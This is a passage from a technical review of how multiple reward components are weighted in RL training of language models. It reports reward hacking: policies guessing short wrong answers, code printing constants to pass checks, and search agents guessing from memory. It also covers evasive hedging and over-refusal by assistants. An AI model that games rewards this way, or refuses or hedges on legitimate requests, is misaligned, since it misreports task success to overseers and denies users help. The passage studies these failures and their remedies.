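The best weights can be found without a search. If some advantages are positive and others negative, the best weights make the weighted sum zero. If all are positive, all the weight goes on the smallest. If all are negative, it goes on the one closest to zero. Before choosing the weights, PAMA sets every negative advantage to zero, so the weighted sum always equals the smallest resulting value, and a response gets credit only if it beats expectations on every component.

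This rule is so strict that it can miss an improvement on every objective. In the painkiller group, none of the four responses is above the group's average on helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty at once. If PAMA applied its formula to each response with these averages as the baseline, all four would get zero and the policy would learn nothing from the group. Yet the policy could improve on all three objectives by moving probability to the frank answer, taking equal amounts from the refusal and from the dose without a warning. The formula would miss this change because it would treat each response separately. He and Maghsudi leave the average over responses out of their derivation and say that this makes no difference, but in this example it does.

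The tests of PAMA used three models of up to 7 billion parameters. GPT-2 learned to write long, positive film reviews, a larger version of GPT-2 learned to be funny and long-winded, and LLaMA-2 learned to be harmless while writing as much as possible. PAMA generally scored higher on both components than a fixed weighted sum or an approximation of multiple gradient descent that takes less computation. In the humour task, the weighted sum increased length but hardly improved humour.

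However, these scores came from the rewards used in training, and one of the two was always length. Higher scores on both show that a policy optimised those rewards better, but nobody checked whether its reviews or jokes were good. The designer also can't choose the trade-off, because PAMA's formula sets the weights.

### What Pareto stationarity guarantees

He and Maghsudi prove that, under certain assumptions, PAMA converges to a Pareto stationary policy. A policy is Pareto stationary if some weights c1 to cK, none of them negative and adding up to one, satisfy

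c1·g1 + ... + cK·gK = 0

No direction then improves all the components at once, at least for very small steps. A policy on the front that training can adjust freely has this property, so the property is a natural target for a convergence proof. He and Maghsudi describe a policy with this property as a balanced trade-off, but the definition doesn't require balance. If a policy is the best possible on harmlessness, as one that refuses everything could be, the gradient for harmlessness is zero, and giving harmlessness all the weight satisfies the equation.

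Training on an ordinary weighted sum leads to the same kind of point, because the gradient of the sum is zero when training converges, so the designer's weights satisfy the equation. Even a dominated policy can come arbitrarily close to satisfying it. For example, if a language model gives nearly all its probability to one bad response for each prompt, it rarely samples an alternative, so the gradients for all the components are close to zero.

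Stationarity is therefore a weak condition. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* that multiple gradient descent may settle at an arbitrary stationary policy that doesn't reflect the trade-off a user asked for.

### Conflict-aware updates that keep the designer's priorities

RACO lets the user set weights. It adapts conflict-averse gradient descent, which Bo Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021. The algorithm considers every direction within a fixed distance of the weighted sum's gradient and picks the one that gives the largest gain to whichever component gains least.

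The correction is a weighted mixture of the gradients, so it can favour a component the user considers unimportant. RACO therefore caps each weight in the correction at the user's own weight. If the user chose 0.8 and 0.2 and the correction would use 0.3 and 0.7, RACO reduces the 0.7 to 0.2.

Chen, Li and colleagues prove that if training converges, it converges to a stationary point of the user's weighted sum. This guarantee is stronger than Pareto stationarity alone, but ordinary training on the weighted sum has the same target. The correction changes the path the parameters take during training, and in a network with many stationary points it may also change which one the policy reaches.

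The choice of training method seems to matter in practice. The researchers trained models on 92,858 pairs of summaries, marking the better summary as preferred for quality and the shorter one as preferred for conciseness. The two preferences conflicted in 60% of the pairs. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters improved on quality under all three methods they compared, but only RACO also improved conciseness. They measured improvement by how strongly the policy favoured the preferred summary in 2,000 pairs that it hadn't trained on.

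The RACO paper also used GPT-5.1 to compare answers to safety-related questions, with instructions to put harmlessness first. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO won 53% to 77% of comparisons across four models and two rival methods, one of them a plain weighted loss. With equal weights, it won 47% to 71%. This outside evaluation therefore confirms an advantage for RACO in most cases, though often a small one.

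*ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets the designer state a priority instead of a weight. When two gradients conflict and their components have equal standing, ORPG removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other, then adds the results. If one component has priority, ORPG leaves its gradient unchanged and adjusts only the other. The rules compare as follows for the two gradients in the toy model.

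| Rule | Direction | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | (1.5, 0.5) | +7.5 | −2.5 |
| Multiple gradient descent | (0.1, 0.7) | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| ORPG, equal standing | (1, 3) | +5 | +1 |
| ORPG, first has priority | (5, 1) | +25 | −9 |

The directions differ in length, so the signs and the balance between the two columns matter more than the totals. Giving the first component priority prevents the second from limiting its improvement, but the second can still get worse.

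When the gradients don't conflict, ORPG partly evens out their lengths, which limits how far a component with a large gradient can dominate the update. Fang and colleagues found that this contributed more to their helpfulness and safety results than handling conflicts did. Much of the benefit may therefore come from correcting the effective weights, which can be off even when the gradients don't conflict.

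Their test on mathematics has the advantage that answers are either right or wrong. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer correctly and to use no more than 4,000 tokens, with correctness taking priority. ORPG averaged 66.7% accuracy with 2,554 tokens per answer. The rival method with the shortest answers averaged 59.3% with 1,392 tokens. Neither result dominates the other, but ORPG's is closer to what the designer asked for, because the reward gave no extra credit for answers far below the limit.

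The run computed both full gradients at each update and took about 22 hours on eight H200 GPUs, so computing separate gradients is practical at least for two components and a model of this size.

### Moving the weights during training

Multiple gradient descent picks new weights at every step. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two schemes that also use the history of the training run.

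The first keeps the weights that a person has chosen. After each step, it tests the policy on validation problems and calculates how much hypervolume the new scores add to the best ones so far. In the next step it multiplies every reward by

0.5 + 1.5 · tanh(added hypervolume)

The multiplier is 0.5 if the policy has added nothing to the front and approaches 2 if it has added a lot, which amplifies training when the front is advancing. It doesn't change the relative weights of the components, because it multiplies the whole sum.

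In standard GRPO, the multiplier shouldn't change anything, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels any factor that all the rewards share. But Lu, Wang and colleagues report differences under GRPO. The scheme raised accuracy from 83.2% to 85.0% and shortened answers from 701 to 619 tokens when the weights favoured accuracy, but lengthened answers from 650 to 731 tokens when they favoured efficiency. If the team used the standard form of GRPO, the differences probably reflect variation between runs. In the other two algorithms they tested, which don't divide by the standard deviation, the multiplier acts more like a change in the learning rate.

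The second scheme needs no human weights. It calculates each component's influence, I_i, as the dot product of its gradient with the sum of all the gradients, and then updates the weights:

new w_i ∝ w_i · e^(η·I_i / μ)

Here η and μ are constants that control how fast the weights move. In the toy model, the gradients add up to (3, 1), so the influences are 15 and −5. With η/μ at 0.01, equal weights become 0.55 and 0.45. The scheme therefore moves weight towards the component with the larger gradient, whereas multiple gradient descent, which is also meant to find good trade-offs, gave that component only 0.3 from the same gradients.

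Lu, Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems, using a reward with three components: accuracy, conciseness and clarity. The policy learned conciseness quickly, and the weight on that component fell to about 0.2, with most of the difference going to accuracy. Simple rules scored all three components, both in training and on the test problems. Such rules are a reasonable check of accuracy but a weak check of clarity.

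They compared the scheme with three fixed sets of weights and concluded that it was better. Their own numbers also contain a good result for fixed weights. They had already trained with fixed weights in the hypervolume experiment, on the same model and problems but with a constant learning rate. For the second scheme, they used a learning rate that declined over time and effectively switched off clipping. These are the results under GRPO, with fixed weights of 0.25 on accuracy and 0.375 on each of the others:

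| Weights and training settings | Accuracy | Tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, settings of the first experiment | 83.7% | 650 | 0.970 |
| Fixed, settings of the second experiment | 83.5% | 842 | 0.950 |
| Gradient-based, settings of the second experiment | 83.6% | 650 | 0.980 |

The gradient-based scheme easily beats fixed weights under the same training settings, but fixed weights under the earlier settings match it almost exactly, so ordinary training settings made about as much difference as the weighting method. Each figure is an average over a run's best checkpoints, so small differences mean little. The three sets of fixed weights were preset, and a search over more sets might have found a better one. With the simpler algorithm REINFORCE, the scheme was still clearly better, reaching 80.2% accuracy against at most 76.4% for fixed weights under the same settings.

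SURF trains a set of policies and adjusts their weights so that the policies offer evenly spaced trade-offs. It starts with evenly spaced weights, trains each policy for a while and measures the distance between the scores of neighbouring policies. It then moves the weights closer together where the scores change fastest, continues training from the existing policies, and repeats. The designer can choose among the resulting trade-offs without having to guess which weights produce them.

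In Deep Sea Treasure, evenly spaced weights had left some gaps 17 times as large as others, and SURF reduced the ratio to 1.45. In the language model experiment, SURF made the spacing more even, but its hypervolume was 4.03 against 3.76 for evenly spaced weights, a difference smaller than the variation between test batches. In Fishwood, evenly spaced weights were already as good by this measure. The language model's scores came from the reward models used in training, so the experiment doesn't show whether readers would notice the difference between neighbouring policies. Even spacing also depends on the scales of the scores. If the designer rescales quality to run from 0 to 10 and leaves faithfulness at 0 to 1, nearly all the measured distance will come from quality, and SURF will choose different weights.

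## How training comes to favour the easiest component

When Lu, Wang and colleagues trained a policy for accuracy, conciseness and clarity together, it learned to be concise first. Learning the easier component first often does no harm, because the policy can improve on the harder one later. But in some runs it never does, or it even loses accuracy that it had at the start. The policy then scores high on some components and very low on the one that matters most, even though every component measures something the designer wants.

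### How quick guesses fill the sample

Suppose a mathematics reward gives one point each for a correct answer, the right format and staying within a length limit. A policy samples eight responses to a hard problem. One is correct but badly formatted, three are quick guesses, and four run past the limit without finishing.

| Response | Number | Correct | Format | Length | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
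| Correct, badly formatted | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Quick guess | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Unfinished | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The correct response and each guess get the same advantage, but there are three guesses, so the total push towards guessing is three times as strong. The next sample will probably contain more guesses. If seven of the eight responses are guesses and the eighth is correct but badly formatted, all eight score 2, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the correct answer.

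A response that was correct, well formatted and short would score 3, and among seven guesses its advantage would be 2.65. The reward therefore favours the best behaviour, but training can only reinforce responses that the policy has sampled, and the policy samples good ones less often as it guesses more.

Something similar can happen with a single reward. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *COPO* that GRPO gets no signal from a prompt if every response to it fails, and that such prompts can be the majority for small models. Their method also compares each prompt's average score with the rest of the batch, which gives a negative advantage to responses to a prompt the policy always fails. This restores a signal, but it can't identify a correct response that the policy never sampled.

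A prompt like this is wasted when there is only one reward, but adding an easy component makes it harmful, because GRPO then directs the whole update towards that component, however small its weight.

### Accuracy lost in five training steps

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) call this process reward-profile collapse in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. It starts with profile aliasing, in which different reward vectors have the same sum, as the correct answer and the guesses do in the table. Shortcut lock-in follows when responses that earn only the easy components dominate the sample.

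They observed it in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which they trained with GRPO on 10,000 mathematics problems, sampling eight responses to each. The reward was an equally weighted sum of accuracy, format and length. The format component required a block of reasoning followed by an answer block and nothing else. The length component gave full credit up to 2,800 tokens and none at 3,000, where generation stopped. A response still reasoning at that point had no closing tags and no length credit, so the model could earn credit for both easy components by finishing early.

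Between steps 35 and 40, the average reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The combined format and length rewards must therefore have risen from 1.19 to 1.88 out of 2. Responses also became much shorter between these steps.

The drop in accuracy also reduced what the policy could learn about accuracy afterwards. If all the problems were equally hard, 91% of groups would have contained a correct response at step 35, but only 53% at step 40. (Real problems vary in difficulty, which lowers both figures.)

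### Giving more weight to what lags

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), recalculates the weights during training. For each component it keeps moving averages of the mean score, m_i, and of the variance, whose square root is σ_i. It also records d_i, the latest change in the mean. It then calculates three signals, which at the default settings are

shortfall = softplus(5 · (m̄ − m_i))

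volatility = 1 + σ_i / m_i

progress = softplus(−5 · d_i)

where m̄ is the average of all the components' means and softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z), a smooth function that is always positive and rises with z. A component scores high on shortfall if it lags behind the others, on volatility if its scores vary a lot relative to their mean, and on progress if it is stagnant or getting worse. AMRP multiplies the three signals and rescales the products so that the weights average 1.

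If the moving averages settled at the step 40 scores, with format and length at about 0.94 each, the weights would be about 2.87 for accuracy and 0.065 for each of the others. A quick guess would then earn 0.13, and a correct but badly formatted answer about 2.9. Most of the difference in weights comes from the shortfall signal, which raises the weight on accuracy relative to format by a factor of 13. Volatility contributes another factor of 3.3.

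Yuan and colleagues tested the trained policies on three sets of competition-style problems. They compared AMRP with fixed weights and with DRBO, an earlier method, here in the version that favours whichever component has improved most recently. These are the average scores out of 100:

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
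| Fixed, equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Fixed, double weight on accuracy | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 80.1 |
| DRBO | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

AMRP has by far the best accuracy, but fixed equal weights give a higher mean score, 75.4 against 66.8. A designer who cared equally about accuracy, format and length should therefore prefer the equal-weights policy, even though it got only 37.5% of the answers right. If format and length share the remaining weight evenly, AMRP's policy scores higher only when accuracy carries more than about 51% of the weight. Hardly anyone wants a well-formatted wrong answer, so it seems fair to call the equal-weights result reward hacking. But the weights are partly at fault, because they misstated what the designer wanted.

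The weights are only part of the explanation, however. The DRBO policy and the policy trained with double weight on accuracy both beat the equal-weights policy on all three components. Training on the equally weighted sum therefore got stuck at a policy that scores lower than both of them even on that sum.

The choice of algorithm also mattered. With the same equal weights, accuracy was 37.5% under GRPO, 52.5% under GDPO and 54.3% under PPO. Another model, DeepSeekMath-7B, didn't collapse even under GRPO with fixed equal weights. Its accuracy rose from 8.5% to 15.9%, while its format and length scores rose to 97.8. Its correct solutions evidently fitted within the limit, so it had less to gain from stopping early.

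There is good evidence that AMRP prevents a large loss of accuracy, but weaker evidence that it improves on the untrained model. The main results come from single runs, and the default settings gave the highest average accuracy in every comparison of settings. The worst setting reached 54.5%, slightly below the untrained model. The progress signal also seems too weak to explain its apparent benefit. Each new batch makes up only a tenth of the moving average, so if mean accuracy was 0.20 and the latest batch scored 0.09, the signal would rise by about 4%. Yet removing the signal lowered final accuracy by 3.6 points, which suggests that variation between runs explains at least part of the difference.

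### A model with two strategies

Yuan and colleagues show that collapse can happen but do not establish when it must. Li and colleagues prove that it always happens under certain conditions in a simplified model. In the model, a policy answers a single prompt and earns 0 or 1 on each of two components, a primary one such as correctness and an auxiliary one such as brevity. It can choose either of two strategies or a third option that earns nothing.

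- The shortcut always earns the auxiliary component, and by luck also earns the primary one with probability η.
- The serious attempt earns both components with probability η. Otherwise, it earns the primary component alone with probability ρ, and nothing if it fails.

The theorem applies to symmetric aggregation rules, which give the same reward when the two scores are swapped. The rule must never lower the reward when a score rises, and it must give a higher reward for one success than for none. A plain sum meets these conditions. If η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO's average update drives the probability of the shortcut towards 1, even if the policy starts out strongly favouring the serious attempt.

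Under a plain sum, the shortcut earns 1 + η on average and the serious attempt earns 2η + (1 − η)ρ. The shortcut's lead is

(1 − η)(1 − ρ)

which is positive whenever both probabilities are below 1. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the shortcut averages 1.10 and the serious attempt 1.01. This lead is small, but it is enough. Li and colleagues simulated the case with a policy that began with 45% serious attempts and only 5% shortcuts. Serious attempts became more common at first, and then the shortcut took over, reaching 99% after about 10,000 updates.

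A real run followed a similar course. Li and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on the sum of correctness and their flawed component that rewards negative answers. Its accuracy matched that of a model trained on correctness alone for most of the run, then fell to 4.4%.

The theorem mostly describes the effect of a symmetric rule. Under such a rule, a brief wrong answer scores as highly as a long correct one, and the brief answer earns its reward more reliably. Ordinary policy-gradient training, which lacks GRPO's division by the standard deviation, also ends at the shortcut. Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on the designer's intent. If the designer values correctness at w_P and brevity at w_A, the shortcut is the worse strategy only when ρ · w_P is greater than w_A. For example, if correctness is worth four times as much as brevity, the shortcut is worse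 only when serious attempts succeed more than 25% of the time.

The model also leaves out the strategy a designer would most want, which is to aim for both components. Suppose such a strategy earned both with probability q and nothing otherwise. Its average summed reward would be 2q, so it would beat the shortcut only if q were above (1 + η)/2. That requires success more than half the time, which is difficult on hard problems. The proof also assumes that training can adjust each strategy's probability separately and follows the average update, whereas a real network shares parameters between prompts and learns from random samples.

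### Training for correct and brief answers

Li and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen3-4B with a brevity component that rewarded responses under 200 tokens. They trained the model for 500 steps on hard mathematics problems with a limit of 512 tokens, then tested it on 1,498 other problems. Pass@4 is the share of problems that a policy solves in at least one of four attempts.

| Reward | Pass@4 | Accuracy per attempt | Share under 200 tokens | Mean length |
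|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.076 | 0.049 | 0.011 | 497 |
| Correctness alone | 0.634 | 0.503 | 0.199 | 310 |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 0.207 | 1.000 | 9 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 0.200 | 1.000 | 9 |
| Brevity only if correct | 0.581 | 0.438 | 0.705 | 175 |

Training on either weighted sum produced a policy that guesses. When asked for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21, a smaller model trained on the equal sum answered 1 in eight tokens, with no working. The correct answer is 4. The guessing policies still beat the untrained model, probably because the 512-token limit cut off most of the untrained model's answers.

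The two sums failed for different reasons. Adding accuracy per attempt to the share of short responses gives 1.21 for the policy trained on the equal sum, 1.14 for the one rewarded for brevity only if correct, and 0.70 for the one trained on correctness alone. Guessing therefore scores highest of the three on the equal sum, and training on that sum produced a policy that guesses. With weights of 0.9 on accuracy and 0.1 on brevity, guessing scores only 0.28, against 0.47 for the policy trained on correctness alone, yet GRPO still produced a policy that guesses. Better weights can correct a reward that scores the wrong policy highest, but they may not be enough when training fails to find the highest-scoring policy.

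Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 did work for the same model when the auxiliary component rewarded negative answers, possibly because the policy had fewer chances to discover the shortcut. A model trained only on correctness gave short responses 20% of the time but negative answers only 4% of the time. In the smaller Qwen3 model, negative answers took over at every auxiliary weight from 0.1 to 0.5, and lowering the weight only delayed this.

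A KL penalty didn't help either. When it was added to the equal sum with a coefficient of 0.01, accuracy per attempt was 0.203, about the same as without the penalty. With a coefficient of 1, accuracy was 0.054, hardly better than the untrained model. Li and colleagues didn't try any coefficients in between. MO-GRPO, which standardises each component separately, also led to guessing.

Training didn't always collapse, though. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on easier problems with an equal sum of the rewards and a brevity limit of 128 tokens, learned to reason within that limit. Its accuracy stayed at or above 0.55, compared with 0.766 when correctness was the only reward.

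### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

The last row of the table comes from Li and colleagues' own method, trust-anchored gating. A gate gives credit for one component only if another is satisfied. Here the component that must be satisfied is called the anchor, and with one auxiliary component the reward is

R = R_anchor · (1 + λ · R_aux) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, as in the main experiments, a wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and a short correct one earns 1. If no response in a group is correct, all the rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing from brevity. In the two-strategy model, the gate reverses the theorem's conclusion, so the policy converges on the serious attempt for any positive λ, as long as attempts sometimes succeed and η is below 1.

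In the experiment, the gated policy kept most of its accuracy and wrote responses 44% shorter than the policy trained on correctness alone. A third of its responses were both correct and short, compared with 12% for the correctness-only policy. Varying λ from 0.25 to 4 made little difference in the smaller model, whose accuracy stayed between 0.254 and 0.282.

However, the gate didn't confine brevity to correct answers. About 37% of the gated policy's responses were short and wrong, compared with 8% after training on correctness alone. Such responses received no reward during training, so the policy seems to have learned to write briefly on problems it could solve and then done the same on ones it couldn't. This may partly explain the drop in pass@4 from 0.634 to 0.581.

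The gate did even better in programming, where the anchor component rewarded passing all the tests. Before training, Qwen3-4B had a pass@4 of 0.459. When the auxiliary component rewarded programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds, training on the equal sum lowered this to 0.350. When it rewarded programs that ran in under 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did, pass@4 fell to 0.108. In one example, the smaller model wrote a program that printed a constant without reading its input. With the gate, pass@4 was 0.595 and 0.585 in the two settings, about the same as the 0.593 from training on correctness alone.

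### Choosing the anchor

A gate requires one component to have priority. In mathematics a designer knows which one that should be, but Li and colleagues wanted a method that could choose it automatically. They train a separate trial policy on each component for 300 steps and measure how far each policy has moved from the starting model. The component whose policy has moved least becomes the anchor, and the main training run starts from the original model.

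The measure is the KL divergence per token, averaged over the trial policy's own responses. A shortcut is typically something the starting model would almost never write, such as a nine-token guess at a hard problem, so a policy that adopts one produces responses that are very improbable under the starting model. In the brevity experiment, the brevity trial moved by 4.18 and the correctness trial by 1.01. In all eight combinations of model and task in the main experiments, the auxiliary trial moved at least 2.8 times as far. Using the trial policy's responses is important because the starting model's responses never include the new shortcut. With the starting model's responses, the brevity trial would have scored 0.15 and the correctness trial 0.68, and brevity would have become the anchor.

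As Li and colleagues acknowledge, a component that moves the policy only slightly isn't necessarily important. A component that the starting model already satisfies nearly every time, such as correct spelling, would hardly move the policy and could easily be chosen as the anchor. A designer who knows what she cares about most should probably choose the anchor herself. The method also can't accommodate several equally important goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, because it allows only one anchor.

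### Reports from search and citation tasks

Li and colleagues invented their auxiliary components to conflict with correctness, so their experiments don't indicate how often useful components conflict in practice. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a case in which each component had a practical purpose. Verma was training an agent to answer questions with a search tool. Rewarding only correct answers did not teach it to search well, because an agent can also earn that reward by guessing from memory.

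Verma's reward was a weighted sum of five parts. The agent earned points for overlap with the reference answer (the F1 score) and for grounding, meaning that the answer's words appeared in the retrieved passages. It lost points for the number of searches, for repeated queries and for malformed tool calls. At step 500, it matched the reference answer exactly on about 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1000, its training score had reached about 0.50 and its grounding was about 88%, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%.

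Training broke down around step 1302, when responses became very long and ran into the length limit. Verma suspected the limit and doubled it, but the run collapsed again by step 1416. The remedy was a correctness gate, which multiplied the four other parts by

F1 / (1 + e^(−F1))

This value is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for an F1 score of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Verma reports that the reward hacking then stopped. This is one practitioner's account of their own runs, so it's weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, but the pattern closely matches the one in the experiments on mathematics.

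Yuan and colleagues found a milder version in a task where the policy received three retrieved passages and had to answer with citations. On ELI5, a set of questions that call for long explanations, training with fixed equal weights raised a Llama model's citation score from 38.9 to 71.7 but lowered its correctness from 21.7 to 14.8. In one example, the passages named Rob Davies as the answer. The response cited the right document and described the Department of Trade and Industry, but never mentioned him. On ASQA, a second question set, the same weights raised both scores.

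Under Verma's formula, a closed gate switches off three penalties along with the grounding reward. An agent that makes ten repeated searches and then answers wrongly therefore gets zero reward, the same as one that searches once and answers wrongly. On questions the agent rarely gets right, almost nothing in the reward discourages wasteful searching.

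## When the sum prefers a policy that is mediocre on every component

A lopsided policy is fairly easy to spot because at least one of its component scores is very low. A uniformly mediocre policy is harder to notice because its scores are all moderate. Two scores of 0.7, for example, may not look like a problem, even though the policy does worse on both components than the designer wants.

A moderate response has the highest weighted sum when it loses little on one component and gains a lot on another. In the example of policies A, B and C, the moderate policy lost slightly too much, so no weights selected it. This can easily happen with helpfulness and harmlessness, because a vague answer is often somewhat useful and rarely very dangerous.

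### A constructed example

The numbers in this example are invented. Half of the requests are ordinary, such as asking how to get back into your own router after forgetting the password. The other half are harmful, such as asking how to break into a neighbour's router. The designer wants full answers to ordinary requests and refusals of harmful ones. A full answer to an ordinary request scores 1.0 for helpfulness but 0.6 for harmlessness, because someone could misuse the instructions. A refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1.0 for harmlessness.

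A hedging policy gives both users a few general remarks about routers, a warning about unauthorised access and a suggestion to call the internet provider. It scores 0.7 on both components for each request. A third policy refuses everything. Each pair of scores gives helpfulness first.

| Policy | Ordinary requests | Harmful requests | Average | Sum at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | (1.0, 0.6) | (0.1, 1.0) | (0.55, 0.80) | 0.675 |
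| Hedging | (0.7, 0.7) | (0.7, 0.7) | (0.70, 0.70) | 0.70 |
| Always refusing | (0.1, 1.0) | (0.1, 1.0) | (0.10, 1.00) | 0.55 |

The hedging policy gets the higher sum, although it handles every request worse than the designer wants. Its average scores are more evenly balanced than the intended policy's, so a designer who monitored each component might think it was better.

Changing the weights makes the intended policy score highest only within a narrow range. If helpfulness has weight w, the intended policy earns 0.8 − 0.25w, hedging earns 0.7 and always refusing earns 1 − 0.9w. The intended policy therefore beats hedging only if w is below 0.40, and beats always refusing only if w is above about 0.31.

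With equal weights, a fourth policy that answers ordinary requests in full and hedges only on harmful ones earns 0.75, which is even more than hedging on everything earns. It scores higher than the intended policy whenever w is above 1/3, so if training can find it, the range of w in which the intended policy scores highest shrinks to between 0.31 and 0.33. No weights would then select the policy that hedges on everything.

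In this example, the sum selects uniform hedging only if the policy hasn't learned to treat the two types of request differently. Suppose it has to treat them alike, and a full answer to a harmful request scores (1.0, 0.0). Answering everything then earns 0.3 + 0.7w, and hedging is best for any w between 0.33 and 0.57.

The result also depends on the harmlessness score of full answers to ordinary requests. If that score were above 0.7 instead of 0.6, the intended policy would beat uniform hedging at equal weights. A designer with this problem may gain more from correcting a harmlessness model that penalises ordinary instructions than from adjusting the weights.

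Some evidence supports the conflict that the example assumes. *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability* (Fu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) used separate reward models to score responses from Phi-2, a small language model. The helpfulness and harmlessness scores had a rank correlation of −0.51 on one set of prompts and −0.61 on another. These correlations don't establish that moderate responses score as well as (0.7, 0.7), which they would have to do for hedging to win.

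### Other rules applied to the same scores

A designer who worries about lopsided policies may choose a rule that rewards balance. In this example, that makes hedging more attractive.

| Rule | Intended | Hedging | Always refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, equal weights | 0.675 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Sum, weight of 0.35 on helpfulness | 0.713 | 0.70 | 0.685 |
| Lower of the two scores for each request | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
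| Product of the two scores for each request | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Helpfulness weight of 0.8 on ordinary requests, 0.1 on harmful ones | 0.915 | 0.70 | 0.595 |

If the reward is the lower of the two scores, hedging gets twice the reward of the intended policy. Hedging beats the full answer even on ordinary requests (0.7 to 0.6), so a policy that could tell ordinary requests from harmful ones would still learn to hedge on both. If the reward is the product of the scores, the full answer wins on ordinary requests (0.60 to 0.49), but hedging easily beats refusal on harmful ones (0.49 to 0.10).

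Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, argue for balance, objecting that a weighted sum gives no control over how evenly a policy does on its objectives. They instead use the generalized Gini function, which sorts a policy's average scores and gives the largest weight to the lowest. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the intended policy scores 0.63 and hedging scores 0.70. The function also satisfies the Pigou-Dalton principle, under which moving some reward from a higher score to a lower one is an improvement if the amount is smaller than the gap between them.

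That principle makes sense for Siddique and colleagues, whose objectives are the interests of different users with an equal claim to fair treatment. Helpfulness and harmlessness have no such claim. If we applied the principle to single responses, helpfulness and harmlessness scores of (0.55, 0.55) would be better than (0.1, 1.0), because they have the same total and are more balanced. But a correct refusal of a harmful request scores (0.1, 1.0), and it should score low on helpfulness and high on harmlessness.

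Weights that depend on the request solve the problem in this example. The intended policy scores highest if helpfulness has a weight above 0.31 on ordinary requests and below 0.33 on harmful ones. ArmoRM's gating network sets weights based on the prompt, and DeepSeek-AI went further by scoring each general prompt on either helpfulness or safety alone.

The drawback is that this method needs a classifier for the requests. If the classifier mistakes an ordinary request for a harmful one and gives helpfulness a weight of 0.1, a full answer scores 0.64 and a refusal scores 0.91, so training teaches the policy to refuse a legitimate request.

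### Evasive answers in Anthropic's early assistants

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes policies that gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Giving one stock reply to every sensitive question looks a lot like hedging.

The harmlessness scores, however, were near the top of the range found in the comparison data, while the helpfulness scores were still ordinary. The researchers concluded that training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. They suspected that harmlessness was easier to learn, because a policy only has to recognise a harmful request and say "I can't answer that".

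The way they collected labels also encouraged evasion. On prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour, crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two responses. The data therefore showed what to avoid but little about what an excellent response looks like, such as one that explains the danger and tries to change the user's mind. The researchers partly solved the problem by training on more helpfulness prompts, which is similar to raising the weight on helpfulness.

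The researchers used a single preference model for helpfulness and harmlessness instead of adding two scores, and varied the mix of training data. A model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa. Larger models were less sensitive to the mix. The researchers suggest that these models may first classify the request and then score the response accordingly, much as request-dependent weights would.

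Later the same year, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) traced the evasiveness to the crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests. The earlier assistant could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable question. In the new method, a model criticised and revised its own answers according to a short list of written principles. A model then judged which of two responses followed the principles better, and these judgements replaced the human harmlessness labels. The preference model learned from these judgements and from human helpfulness labels.

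The resulting policies explained their objections to harmful requests, and crowdworkers rated them less harmful than the earlier assistants at the same level of helpfulness. But Bai and colleagues had told these crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive response when two were equally harmless, so part of the improvement reflects a better definition of harmlessness. Under the old definition, an empty refusal counted as an excellent answer, and changing the weights could not have fixed that.

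### What over-refusal rates can reveal

Over-refusal means refusing a request that is safe to answer. How often it happens depends heavily on the prompts. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, put thousands of benchmark prompts to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. The models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the prompts from XSTest, an older collection of safe questions that look unsafe, and 15.2% to 45.2% of those from FalseReject, a newer collection.

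Developers' own figures tend to be much lower. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's refusal rates on benign requests as 0.23% for Opus 4.5 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. In the system card for the newer Opus 5, Anthropic reports one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

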